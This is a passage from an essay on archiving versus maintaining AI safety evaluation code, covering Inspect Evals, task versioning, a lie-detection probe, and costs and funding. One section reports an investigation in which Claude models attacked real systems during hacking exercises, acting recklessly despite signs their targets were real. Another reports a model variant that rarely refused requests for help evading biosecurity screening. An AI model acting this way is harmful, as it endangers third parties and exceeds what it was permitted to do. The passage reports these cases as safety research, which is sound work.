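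Most of these tests began as code published with a paper. Volunteers ported many of them to Inspect. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they organised this work in the project's first eight months. A group of five to ten engineers worked for five weeks under one technical project manager. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan that covered the method, the scoring and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began. Volunteers then worked in pairs and tested each other's code on part of the data.

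Before accepting a port, the maintainers ran a leading model on it and required the score to be within 5 percent of the score from the original code. Larger differences were fairly common, often because of unpublished details such as the temperature, and somebody had to investigate each one. Abbas and colleagues do not specify whether the 5 percent is absolute or relative, the same ambiguity that Sarkar found.

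Cost limits what such a comparison can show. Contributors ran the whole test if they could afford to, but often used a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 percent of the questions. If the reference score is 80 percent and a contributor runs a correct port on 100 random questions, the result will be more than 5 points off by chance about one time in six. The same sample can easily miss a bug that lowers the score by 3 points. The 5 percent rule is therefore good at catching gross errors, such as a broken scoring function, but a pass is weak evidence that two versions are equivalent.

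Tests of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to check. These tests have few tasks, and a model may not complete any of them. A score of zero could mean that the tasks are difficult or that a tool is broken, so contributors had to read the logs to find out which.

Whenever somebody updated an evaluation that had already passed, the maintainers had to repeat the manual tests. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a substantial burden that they wanted to automate, and they have since automated some of it. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes a nightly run of the slower tests, but as of May 2026 contributors still had to run a changed evaluation themselves, for example on ten questions, and check that it worked from start to finish.

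Changes in other software can break an evaluation even when its own code stays the same. In *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's funding proposal from autumn 2025, the maintainers wrote that some evaluations had stopped working when Hugging Face moved to a version 4.0.0, and that others can start working differently "without being noticed". UK AISI also had to fix a failure in the underlying framework that appeared with version 3.31 of the library that connects programs to OpenAI's models.

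### Why Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* says the maintainers could no longer keep up quality and compatibility in a single package. It describes two conflicts, the first between stable results and ease of use.

Each evaluation should have fixed versions of its dependencies so that its results stay stable. People should also be able to install the whole collection with one command and run any test in it. But if one evaluation requires version 3 of a library and another requires version 4, the two cannot share an environment. The maintainers could loosen the requirements so that everything installs together, but then results may change with the next update. They could also give each evaluation its own container or virtual environment (a separate set of Python libraries), but they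 found that these options make more work for developers and users. A snapshot of a single paper avoids this conflict because it has to satisfy only one set of requirements.

The second conflict is between quality and openness. Users want tests they can trust, which requires thorough checks, but these had become slow enough to discourage contributors.

The maintainers replaced submissions with a register. Authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and send Inspect Evals a short file that describes it and links to it. The file must include the 40-character hash of one commit, a saved version of the code. Users download that commit, install its dependencies separately and run the test. If the authors improve their code, the register keeps pointing to the old commit until somebody updates the entry and the listed maintainers have had a chance to comment.

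Automatic checks confirm that the repository is public and the commit exists. For new entries and major changes, Anthropic's model Claude also checks whether the task is there, whether the description matches the code and whether the code does anything malicious, such as stealing passwords. These checks do not compare results with published ones. Inspect Evals encourages but no longer requires authors to follow its quality guidelines, and it plans to show users how well each entry meets them.

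The register makes each evaluation more stable, because a change to one can no longer break another. But much of the maintenance now falls to authors who may lose interest after their paper comes out, which is why Hinsen considers project scripts the most vulnerable layer. The register also stores only the code's address and hash, so if an author deletes the repository, users will need a copy from somewhere else, such as Software Heritage.

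The roughly 120 existing evaluations stay in the package, and the maintainers still accept corrections to them. They point out that Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, went through the same change when its shared collection grew too large. People can now also keep TransformerLens adapters in their own packages, as *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains, although they can still contribute them to the main library.

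### Comparing new results with old ones

If a maintained evaluation changes between two runs, the scores may differ even when the models are equally good. Inspect Evals therefore gives each task a version such as 3-A, following the rules in its *Task Versioning*. The number goes up when a change could affect results, for example a new prompt, a different dataset or a corrected scoring rule. The letter advances when a change affects only how people start the task, such as renaming the option `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-B and 4-B may not be.

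Task versions are separate from the package version. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a correction to an evaluation as a bug fix, which raises only the last part of the package's version number. A researcher who upgrades from, say, 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 might expect nothing important to change, so papers should report the task version as well.

MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, when the maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes. More time can raise a model's score. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the problem with made-up scores. If GPT-4o gets 90.9 percent on the old version and GPT-5 gets 95.5 percent on the new one, the reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the longer limit. The guide suggests either rerunning GPT-4o on the new version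 or running GPT-5 on the old one.

Maintainers can rerun the old model only while it is available, which for GPT-4o means until January 2027. To run the new model on the old version of the evaluation, they need a frozen release that still works. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows how to find the last commit before the change and install it with one command. This restores the old evaluation code, but the installer may still choose current versions of any dependencies that the code did not pin. The old code may also send a setting that the new model's API rejects, as Anthropic's now rejects temperature. Both approaches get harder with time, so maintainers who expect to need a comparison should run both versions while they can.

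It is also hard to measure how much a change matters. In the guide's sample output, GPT-4o wins a medal in 31.8 percent of competitions with the longer limit and 18.2 percent with the shorter one. The standard errors are about 10 and 8 points, so the 14-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The register prevents some of these changes by requiring authors to pin the version of any outside files that a test downloads. Pinning does not help if the files disappear. Version 3-A of MLE-Bench leaves out a competition about recognising whale calls because its data was no longer available. A stored copy, if the licence allowed one, would have kept the set of tasks the same.

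Stored outputs can make a new run unnecessary. If researchers keep a model's full responses, whether they can still use its old results depends on what changed:

| What changed in the evaluation | Can researchers update an old model's score from its saved responses? |
|---|---|
| The scoring rule or the answer key | Yes, by marking the responses again |
| Some questions were dropped | Yes, by leaving those questions out |
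| Some questions were added | No, only the shared questions are comparable |
| The prompt, the time limit or the available tools | No |
| The name of an option | The old score is still valid |

Marking saved responses again is the only way to update an old result for a model that a company has withdrawn. It also takes far less compute than another run, because it usually needs no GPU unless another language model does the marking.

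### Does "active maintenance" serve both goals?

In *Active Maintenance*, Peer, Orr and Coppock (2021) propose keeping archived code reproducible by having somebody open it from time to time, run it on a current computer and repair whatever has broken.

They tested the need for this at Yale University's archive for social-science studies, where staff accept code only after confirming that it gives the published results. They picked 20 studies at random from those archived between 2009 and 2019. In early 2020, 13 of them still ran with the latest software after small adjustments, such as correcting folder names. The other seven produced more serious errors. An experienced analyst could resolve at least some of the errors in six of these studies, and three, including two of those six, had errors that required information from the authors.

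The sample was only 20 studies, so the true failure rate in the archive could be from about 15 to 60 percent. Eighteen of the 20 used Stata, a commercial statistics program, so the result is weak evidence about machine-learning code, which depends on many more libraries.

The archive's staff had also translated the code of 11 studies into the free language R so people could use it without a Stata licence. Eight of the 11 translations failed, some because of simple typing errors and three because R packages had changed or disappeared. The translations were meant to make the studies last longer but did worse than the originals, so a port will not necessarily outlive the code it came from.

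In 2017 Coppock deposited the code for a study of whether some voters had hidden their support for Donald Trump from pollsters. Two years later the code stopped with an error, because the developers of an R package had removed the function it used for estimating uncertainty. Coppock rewrote that part with another package, and the staff confirmed that the code gave the published results again. The repair took only about ten emails and an hour of work, partly because Coppock was still around and remembered the code. Regular checks make that more likely, since they find a fault within a year or two.

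For the probe, active maintenance would mean running the old scripts on the old model every year with current libraries and comparing each *p* with the stored reference outputs. A check in early 2026 would have found the errors from Transformers v5, and probably the change of precision. The reviewer would then have a version that runs on a modern GPU, and the safety team could start step 2 of its port from code that already works with current libraries. Peer and colleagues make a similar point about an analysis of voters' preferences from 1989, written in FORTRAN, which nobody could extend to modern data if it survived only in a container.

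But active maintenance only partly reconciles the two goals. Every repair makes the code less like the version that produced the 91 percent. If the repaired version gives 89 percent, the reviewer needs the original to find out whether the repair or the paper is wrong, so the group must also keep the 2023 snapshot unchanged. Annual checks keep the old result reproducible on new software, but they don't produce the trained probe that the safety team still needs for its new model.

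Peer and colleagues recommend ongoing maintenance only for important studies and decline to say which studies those are. Maintenance also cannot help with the comparison with Claude 2.0, because repairing the scripts will not make that model available again.

### Using the old snapshot to test a port

The safety team finishes its port and tests it on 1,000 answers from the new model, where it scores 70 percent. For comparison, the team runs the 2023 snapshot on 1,000 answers that the old model gave to the same questions, and the old probe scores 90 percent, close to the published 91. All the figures in this example are invented.

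A gap of 20 points is far too large to be chance with 1,000 answers each. It could mean that false answers are harder to detect in the new model, which would matter to anyone who planned to monitor it, or that the port has a bug. The team can tell which by running the port on the old model, where they already know what the result should be.

The team first runs the port with the probe's original *w* and *b*, which tests only whether the port reads the right activations. It then retrains the probe on the old training answers, which also tests the training code.

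| Code | Model | Probe | First result | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Old | Original | 90% | 90% |
| Port | Old | Original | 61% | 90% |
| Port | Old | Retrained | 72% | 90% |
| Port | New | Retrained | 70% | 84% |

The port does badly on the old model too, so it must have a fault. Since it fails even with the original *w* and *b*, at least part of the fault is in a step before the training.

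The team now compares the port's activations with the snapshot's for each answer. In each batch, they match for the longest answer and differ for the shorter ones. A GPU processes a batch as a block of texts of equal length, so the software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. The snapshot put the blanks at the start, but the port puts them at the end and then reads the last token, which for most answers is a blank. The position of the blanks is one of the settings that TransformerLens warns developers not to copy from one model to another.

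After the team corrects this, the port scores 90 percent on the old model and 84 percent on the new one. With the original *w* and *b*, every value of *p* on the old model is within 0.01 of the snapshot's. A bug in the port caused most of the apparent difference between the models.

The remaining 6 points could have several causes. Success on the old model does not test the parts of the port that apply only to the new one, such as its map of the layers and its template. The team has to check those against a reference implementation of the new model, as in step 3. It should also try other layers, since the best one may not be halfway through. It should choose between them using answers outside the 1,000 test answers, to avoid picking a layer that just happened to do best on the test. It should check the labels too, because the new model may give more answers that are only partly false. If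 the score stays near 84 percent after these checks, the team can reasonably report that this kind of probe works less well on the new model.

Without the snapshot, the team could compare its results only with the paper's 91 percent. It could still run the port on the old model, but a score of 72 percent might then result from a faulty port, a different revision of the model or a mistake in the paper. The team also could not compare activations answer by answer, which is how it found the blank tokens.

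The test works only if the port's libraries can still load the old model. For the four models that LMMs Engine can use only with a version of Transformers below 5.0, a port written for version 5 would fail before it produced any activations. The team could then make its port work with both versions, at least long enough for one comparison. If the old model no longer runs anywhere, the team can still use the activations that the group saved in 2023 to test the scoring code and the original *w* and *b*. That test would not have revealed the blank tokens, because that bug was in the code that collects activations.

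## What does each goal cost, and who pays?

Preparing a snapshot takes its authors a few days. After that, an archive pays to store it, and anyone who wants to run it has to get it working again. Maintenance takes somebody's time every year, and that time is much harder to fund.

### What the authors pay for a snapshot

Suppose the probe's developers spend three days on their snapshot. On the first day, they pin the environment and build the container image. On the second, they save the reference outputs and write the hardware notes and instructions. On the third, a colleague who has never seen the code follows the instructions on a clean machine, and the developers fix whatever fails and deposit the files.

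A busy group will be tempted to skip the third day. Littauer, Wilson and colleagues (2025) warn in *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* that people neglect documentation because it takes hours away from research. People also leave out things that seem obvious to them but not to the next person. A colleague who does a trial run finds these gaps while the developers still remember how to fill them.

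The developers may not have to pay for storage, because Zenodo is free. Dryad, another research archive, is free to read but charges depositors. An undated page from the CERN & Society Foundation, which collects donations for Zenodo, lists Dryad's prices as €129 for a record of up to 5 gigabytes, €155 for 5 to 10 gigabytes and €670 for 10 to 50 gigabytes. The University of Geneva charges 100 Swiss francs per terabyte a year for its archive, Yareta, or a one-time fee of 2,000 francs per terabyte. Each organisational unit can store up to 50 gigabytes there for free.

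| What the group deposits | Size | Zenodo | Dryad | Yareta, paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, probe, data and saved activations | Under 5 GB | Free | €129 | Free |
| The same, with the container image and the 7-billion-parameter model | About 24 GB | Free | €670 | Free |
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | Free, using the extra allowance | Above the listed sizes | About 280 francs |
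| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | Too large | Above the listed sizes | About 4,000 francs |

The last two prices for Yareta assume that the university charges in proportion to size.

Yareta's single payment option costs as much as 20 years of annual bills. The Swiss National Science Foundation will fund only the single payment, presumably because a grant ends after a few years and annual bills would continue. Maintenance is harder to pay for in advance because nobody knows years ahead what will break.

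### What the archives cost

Zenodo cannot charge for deposits. CERN's policies do not allow it to accept money for a service, though it can accept donations, according to the CERN & Society Foundation's *By Researchers, For Researchers, Supported by You*. Invest in Open Infrastructure, which keeps a directory of services for open research, lists "contributions" as Zenodo's main source of funding and gives no total budget. A service manager and a team of four developers and supporters run Zenodo with a great deal of help from CERN's IT department, which provides its storage, databases and networks. CERN's general budget therefore probably covers much of the cost.

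The French news site Next INpact (2018) put Software Heritage's funding at €800,000 to €1 million a year, nearly half of it from Inria. The team then had about ten people, six of them full time. It now has about 20, according to Software Heritage, so the budget must have grown. Assuming each person costs €70,000 a year, salaries alone come to €1.4 million a year, or about a third of a cent for each of the 421 million archived projects.

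Many organisations share this cost. CNRS has pledged €100,000 a year. The French Open Science Committee's *Research Data Alliance and Software Heritage supported by SCOSS* (2024) reports that a French state fund gave €450,000 for 2020 to 2023 and another €150,000 for 2024. According to a 2024 leaflet from Software Heritage, libraries can join for €2,000 to €50,000 a year, with a 25 percent discount if more than ten join through one consortium.

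Some of the money is for new work. The Sloan Foundation's *Inria Fondation* (2025) describes a $575,000 grant for tools that help universities keep track of their software, and for staff to help them use the tools. The grant does not directly pay to keep old files readable. Software Heritage also depends heavily on French public bodies, and in 2025 it set up an advisory board whose tasks include finding a sustainable financial model. An archive is also software that somebody has to maintain, so a snapshot still depends on maintenance, although the author no longer has to do it.

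### What a revival costs

How much work a revival takes depends on what has broken and who is available to help. Coppock repaired the code on Trump voters in about an hour. Guix's developers needed a virtual machine with an old clock to rebuild software from 2019. For the probe, a reviewer might need only a day if they can rent the right type of GPU, but could need several weeks if they have to move the scripts to a new version of PyTorch and explain every changed value of *p*.

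Missing information makes reproducing research much more expensive. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a project that tried to replicate 193 experiments in cancer biology. The original data were public for only four of them, and none was described in enough detail to repeat. Replicating each paper cost $52,574 on average and took 197 weeks, or nearly four years. These figures include laboratory work that no archive could have replaced, so they don't measure the cost of reviving code. But the original researchers could have stored their data and written down their methods for far less than others spent working without them.

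### What maintenance costs

The largest cost of maintenance is usually staff time, and it is hard to predict. *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (Patra, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) is a report on a workshop for people with software and training grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the notes from one discussion, a postdoc lost six months when the National Center for Atmospheric Research changed supercomputers, and operating system upgrades can be just as painful.

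This is one line in a set of notes, with no details of the software or what went wrong, so it shows only that such losses happen. Assuming the postdoc costs $100,000 a year with overheads, the move cost $50,000. The NSF's Elements grants for software pay up to $600,000 over up to three years, so a single change of machine could use up a twelfth of the largest grant without adding a feature or producing a result.

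The computing for tests often costs less. Inspect Evals set a $100 limit for checking a port, and at that limit one round of checks on all of the roughly 120 evaluations would cost about $12,000. Testing the probe costs even less, because the language model only has to read 2,000 saved answers. Tests of agents can cost much more, because each task may take the model hours.

People often budget for maintenance as a fixed share of what the software cost to develop, such as 20 percent a year. This might work for an organisation with hundreds of programs, where high and low maintenance costs average out. It works badly for a single piece of research code, because the amount of work depends mostly on changes to the software and hardware the code relies on. If the probe took 100 days to develop, the rule would give its developers 20 days a year. Coppock's code needed one hour of work after two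 years, while the postdoc's needed six months for one new machine. A short script with dozens of dependencies could take more work to maintain in a year when many of them change than it took to write.

### Who pays for maintenance

The report from the 286-participant NSF workshop describes money for updating and maintaining software as really hard to get. It is often easier to fund a new tool that does nearly the same thing as an old one, because the new one counts as novel. A three-year grant may end just as the software becomes usable. The NSF offers grants for sustaining software, but some participants saw them as "terminal funding", the last money a project gets. These views come from people who would benefit from more funding, but who also know best what they have had to turn down or abandon.

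Kowalski, Almgren and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering*, point out that researchers make decisions about software over the life of a project, but the software needs maintenance for much longer. By the time the probe breaks, the grant that paid for it may have ended and its author may have left.

A few funders try to fill this gap. *The tragic death of open source research software*, a post by lgatto, names the UK's Research Software Maintenance Fund, run by the Software Sustainability Institute, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's programme for open-source software in science. The post says such funding is rare and does not always go to maintenance.

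Software Heritage's *The invisible code running the world (and who pays for it)* (2026) reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has invested $15 million in the people who maintain widely used software for Python, R and Julia. Dario Taraborelli of the Initiative estimated that closing the funding gap would take $10 billion a year. The article does not explain how Taraborelli arrived at this figure, so it is better read as a claim that the gap is enormous than as a budget. Funding alone also does not guarantee maintenance. A European Commission official said that the EU had put €800 million into open source, but that much of the resulting code was never properly maintained.

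AI safety tools have similar funding difficulties. The developers of TransformerLens asked for bridge funding on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. Arcadia Impact published a funding proposal for Inspect Evals, a collection of AI evaluations, even though a government institute had helped create it.

Some tools get steadier support from an institution or from their users. Patra and colleagues cite PETSc and Trilinos, two scientific computing libraries that US national laboratories have supported for many years. Globus, a service that researchers use to move large files, is free in its basic form and charges institutions for extra features. The probe has few users and nothing obvious to sell, so this would be hard to copy.

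A group that does find donors can choose who handles the money. Littauer and colleagues discuss fiscal sponsors, organisations that receive and spend donations on behalf of software projects. These sponsors may take a tenth as much in overheads as a university. If a university took 40 percent of a $50,000 donation and a sponsor took 4 percent, the project would have $48,000 to spend with the sponsor instead of $30,000 with the university. But getting accepted by a sponsor is slow, and only some countries have them.

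Even a well-funded project may depend on very few people. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* describes a survey in which a third of the maintainers worked alone, and three people or fewer maintained almost three quarters of the projects. The survey covered open-source software in general, so research tools could be better or worse off. But a tool that only one person understands can stop working if that person is no longer available, however much funding it has.

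Funders can support both goals. In 2026 Software Heritage and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on important open-source software, agreed to archive the projects the agency supports. Archiving adds little to the cost of maintaining the projects and means their code survives if the funding stops.

### How often do scientific projects die?

Little money goes to maintaining scientific software, but Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* that it lasts slightly longer than comparable software from outside science.

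They started with 131 million public projects and kept those with at least 10 files, more than 300 commits, at least three authors, more than six months of continuous activity and a last commit later than November 2018. They then had OpenAI's models read each project's introductory text file, and identified 18,247 scientific projects. For comparison, they picked twice as many non-scientific projects of similar size, age and number of authors. They counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the six months before their data ended in spring 2023.

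At any given time, a scientific project had an 8 percent lower risk of being abandoned than a similar non-scientific one, but 64 percent of the scientific projects were already inactive.

The type of software matters much more. Malviya Thakur and colleagues sorted the projects into the upper three of Hinsen's layers and calculated how long each kind survived on average over a period of 15 years:

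| Layer | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Code for a particular publication | 3.9 years |
| Tools for one discipline | 6.5 years |
| Scientific infrastructure | 7.4 years |

This supports Hinsen's view that project scripts are the most vulnerable. It probably also overstates how long they last, because the study left out most such code. Of 227,820 machine-learning projects listed on the website Papers with Code, fewer than 4 percent were large and active enough to qualify. The probe's scripts, which a small group wrote for one paper, would almost certainly not have qualified. Hasselbring and colleagues included such one-off repositories in an earlier study, and found that half of those in computational science were active for 15 days or less.

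An active project can be poorly maintained if its developers add features while old functions break, and a finished program may work perfectly for years without a commit. The researchers got similar results with longer periods of inactivity, up to two years, so their main finding does not depend on where they set the limit.

They also found that abandonment was 14 percent less likely when core developers had US government email addresses, and 8 percent more likely when some had academic ones, possibly because students and postdocs move on. This doesn't show that government support made the projects last, since governments may choose projects that would have lasted anyway. The data are also more than three years old. Littauer and colleagues mention the longer life of research software but warn that recent political and financial changes have put many researchers out of work at once, which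 could leave a lot of software unmaintained.

### How many revivals make maintenance cheaper?

These invented but plausible figures compare the work each goal requires for the probe. Preparing the snapshot takes 3 days, and each revival takes 10. Maintaining the probe takes 30 days a year for five years, including porting it to one new model each year. The figures exclude storage for now.

Maintenance then takes 150 days in total, and a snapshot with *n* revivals takes 3 + 10*n* days. The snapshot takes less work than maintenance up to 14 revivals (143 days) and more from 15 (153 days). Few papers are likely to attract 15 people who each want to re-run the code from scratch, so a snapshot is much less work for checking the 91 percent.

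The result depends on the assumptions, though:

| What changes | Largest number of revivals at which the snapshot is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Each revival takes 30 days | 4 |
| Each revival takes 2 days | 73 |
| The first revival takes 10 days, and later ones reuse it and take 2 | 69 |
| Maintenance takes 10 days a year | 4 |
| Maintenance continues for ten years | 29 |

The fourth row shows how much reviewers could save by publishing their repairs. A reviewer who gets the image running on a new GPU can deposit the working version next to the original, so the next person does not have to solve the same problem.

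Lighter forms of maintenance can take as little work as a snapshot even if only one person wants to re-run the code. Suppose the group keeps the old result working by checking the scripts once a year, as Peer and colleagues recommend, and each check takes 2 days. Over five years, the original snapshot and the checks take 13 days, the same as a snapshot with one revival. But the group has to do the checks whether or not a reviewer ever appears. If only one paper in ten attracts a reviewer, snapshots for all ten take 40 days, including the one revival, while snapshots with annual checks take 130.

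Leaving out storage makes little difference for the probe. If a working day costs 500 Swiss francs, the three days of preparation cost 1,500 francs and five years of maintenance cost 75,000. At Yareta's one-off price, storing the probe's 24 gigabytes would cost 48 francs even without the free allowance. For a model with a trillion parameters, storage would cost 4,000 francs, more than the preparation.

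The totals also don't show who does the work. With five revivals, the snapshot takes 53 days of work, of which the authors do only three. If a fourth day of preparation shortened each revival from 10 days to 8, it would save the reviewers 10 days in total. The authors would gain nothing from the extra day except perhaps a better reputation, so a journal or funder that wants good snapshots may have to require them.

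For the safety team, the calculation looks quite different, because no number of revivals will make the old probe work on a new model. Suppose that a team starting from the snapshot needs 10 days to revive it and another 20 to port it. A team using a maintained version needs one day to install it. The table gives the total cost over five years if one or more teams want to use the probe on each year's new model:

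| Teams per year | Each team starts from the snapshot | Somebody maintains the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 days | 155 days |
| 2 | 303 days | 160 days |
| 3 | 453 days | 165 days |

With one team a year, the choice makes little difference. With two or more, maintenance takes much less effort overall, but the maintainer does 150 days of work that mostly benefits other people. Unless the teams share that work or a funder pays for it, each team may end up making its own port.

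AI coding agents should reduce the work of both revivals and ports, but the price of running a model is a poor guide to how much. *The second half of harness design* reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Preparing data, checking results and correcting errors can still take weeks or months, so an estimate has to include human effort and the consequences of mistakes. For the probe, this means the time a reviewer spends checking that the agent repaired the scripts without changing the method. If agents cut the work of both revivals and maintenance to a fifth, the break-even point moves only from 14 revivals to 13. Agents would change the choice between the two only if they helped one more than the other. Revivals may well benefit more, because an agent can compare its work with the stored value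 of *p* for every answer, whereas nobody knows in advance what score a port should get on a new model.

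## Which goal matters more for safety methods?

Archiving software takes less work than maintaining it, but it isn't always more important. A snapshot of the probe takes three days to prepare and does little for a team that has to monitor a new model next month. *Open Source Research Software* (Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recommends both goals, but few groups maintain their software for long. Hasselbring and colleagues measured the time between the first and last changes to more than 5,000 research repositories. The median was five years for repositories cited in computer-science publications and eight months for those cited in preprints, many of them about AI. In computational science, a third of the repositories were active for less than a day.

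Hardly anyone has asked which goal matters more for AI safety methods. People could reasonably prioritize maintenance or archival snapshots, or consider neither very important. The evidence for each position comes partly from other fields, so applying it to safety work takes some inference.

### The case for maintenance

A safety method is useful only on models it can run on, and a finding about an old model may not hold for a new one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, has a set of requests for help with evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused these requests even with their separate filters turned off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with the full safeguards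 that customers get had refused all along.

Anyone who relied on the result for GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about that early variant. The timing also mattered. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If SecureBio had needed ten days to get old test software working first, as in the invented figures for the probe, OpenAI would have had 8 days to respond before the release instead of 18.

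TASTE is a less clear-cut example. It tests how well a model chooses between two proposals for AI safety research, which matters to companies that want AI to do some of that research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected judgments from experienced researchers and kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed clearly. They estimate that other researchers agree with these judgments 77 percent of the time. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

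By November, the August scores no longer covered the newest models. Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Nobody could have learned this from the August results, since newer models are usually better at other tasks.

But 92 pairs are too few to rank models. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 out of 20 runs. A model a few points below 50 percent may therefore be no worse than chance, and even Fable 5's 60 percent could be luck. The rerun gives no sign that newer models have improved, and only weak evidence that they have got worse.

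The best reply to this position is that maintenance alone makes results impossible to compare. Wang could compare November's scores with August's only because the 92 pairs and the researchers' judgments had stayed the same. The software that presents a test to a model can matter as much as the questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard program, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a program that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. If the maintainers had switched from one program to the other without recording it, readers would have attributed the 37-point gain to the model.

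Some tests need both regular updates and archived versions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has models write research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compares the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. This works less well for a model trained on the 2026 papers, because its proposals may draw on them. *IdeaTaste* plans to use later years' publications as they appear. Its maintainers will have to keep moving the cut-off date, but must also save each year's version so that people can check the scores.

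### The case for snapshots

People who prioritize snapshots argue that a dispute about what happened can be settled only with the original materials. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

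The investigation needed four kinds of record:

| Record | What investigators could ask with it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of the runs | Which runs reached real systems, and what did the model write before each action? |
| The models themselves | Would the model have acted differently if it had seen different evidence? |
| Activations, which require the same models | Did the model's internal state match what it wrote? |
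| Training data and transcripts of training runs | Did training encourage the behaviour? |

The transcripts were valuable partly because the company had kept so many. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts it had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nobody knew in January that this transcript would matter, so a policy of keeping only important ones would probably have lost it. If the average transcript takes up 100 kilobytes, which is only a guess, all 481 million take up about 48 terabytes, which a company that trains large AI models can easily afford to store.

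But the investigators could not tell from transcripts whether the models believed they were in a simulation, which was the main question. Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in one. The investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly said this of about 1 percent of the evidence.

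They also restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had seen. At one of these points, adding stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned this line of attack only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

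In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Investigators with access only to the newer models would have underestimated how often Mythos 5 did this.

Anthropic changed its published explanation because of these records. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The other two kinds of record were less useful. Activation readings only weakly suggested a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, and the training records did not reveal a single cause.

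However, none of this was an exact re-run, because the original exercise had involved the live internet and real companies, which the investigators could not store and should not attack again. They had another Claude model imitate the outside systems' responses, and Anthropic warns that such imitations are imperfect. The argument for snapshots is therefore stronger for transcripts and models than for complete copies of the environment.

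A supporter of maintenance can also point out that old records explained the failure only after it had happened. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted targets, so preserving those tests perfectly would not have filled the gap. The company has since added such a test, and somebody now has to keep it working on each new model. Reading the old transcripts also required current software, including Claude, which reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic first search had flagged.

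### What European law requires companies to keep

A law requiring companies to keep old AI systems working would settle part of the question. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* sets a ten-year rule, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices or those employers use to select job applicants. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

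The ten years begin when the provider puts the system on the market or into service. During that time, the provider must keep five things available for national authorities, as the EU AI Act lists them:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of its quality management system
- the documentation of any changes that outside assessors approved
- the assessors' decisions and other documents
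- the declaration that the system meets EU requirements

All five are documents. Article 18 does not require a container image, the model's weights or a program that still runs, so a provider could comply with the article even if nobody can start the system. Most safety research is also outside its scope. If a company used the 2023 probe to monitor a high-risk system, the technical documentation might describe the probe, but Article 18 would not require anyone to keep it working.

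An investigator could still use the documents to find out which version of a model a company had tested and what the test found. But documents alone would not be enough for an investigation like Anthropic's, in which researchers restarted the model with different evidence. A company that wants to be able to run such an investigation in 2036 has to decide for itself to keep the model, because providers often withdraw models from public use within two years.

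### The case for neither

In a 2009 workshop paper, *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Drummond argued that repeating an experiment exactly is not worth much. Drummond used "replicability" to mean exact repetition and "reproducibility" to mean getting the same result from an experiment that differs in some way. Scientists learn more from reproducibility, because it shows that the result does not depend on the details that changed. If a probe catches false answers only with one version of PyTorch, the finding has little value.

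On this view, useful ideas survive because people reimplement them. The probe's formula fits on one line, and a competent programmer could write new code for it in an afternoon. A third group that gets 90 percent with its own code, its own questions and another model has learned much more than a reviewer who gets 91 percent from the old scripts, and it doesn't need anyone to maintain those scripts. AI coding agents strengthen the argument because they make it easier to write new code from a description.

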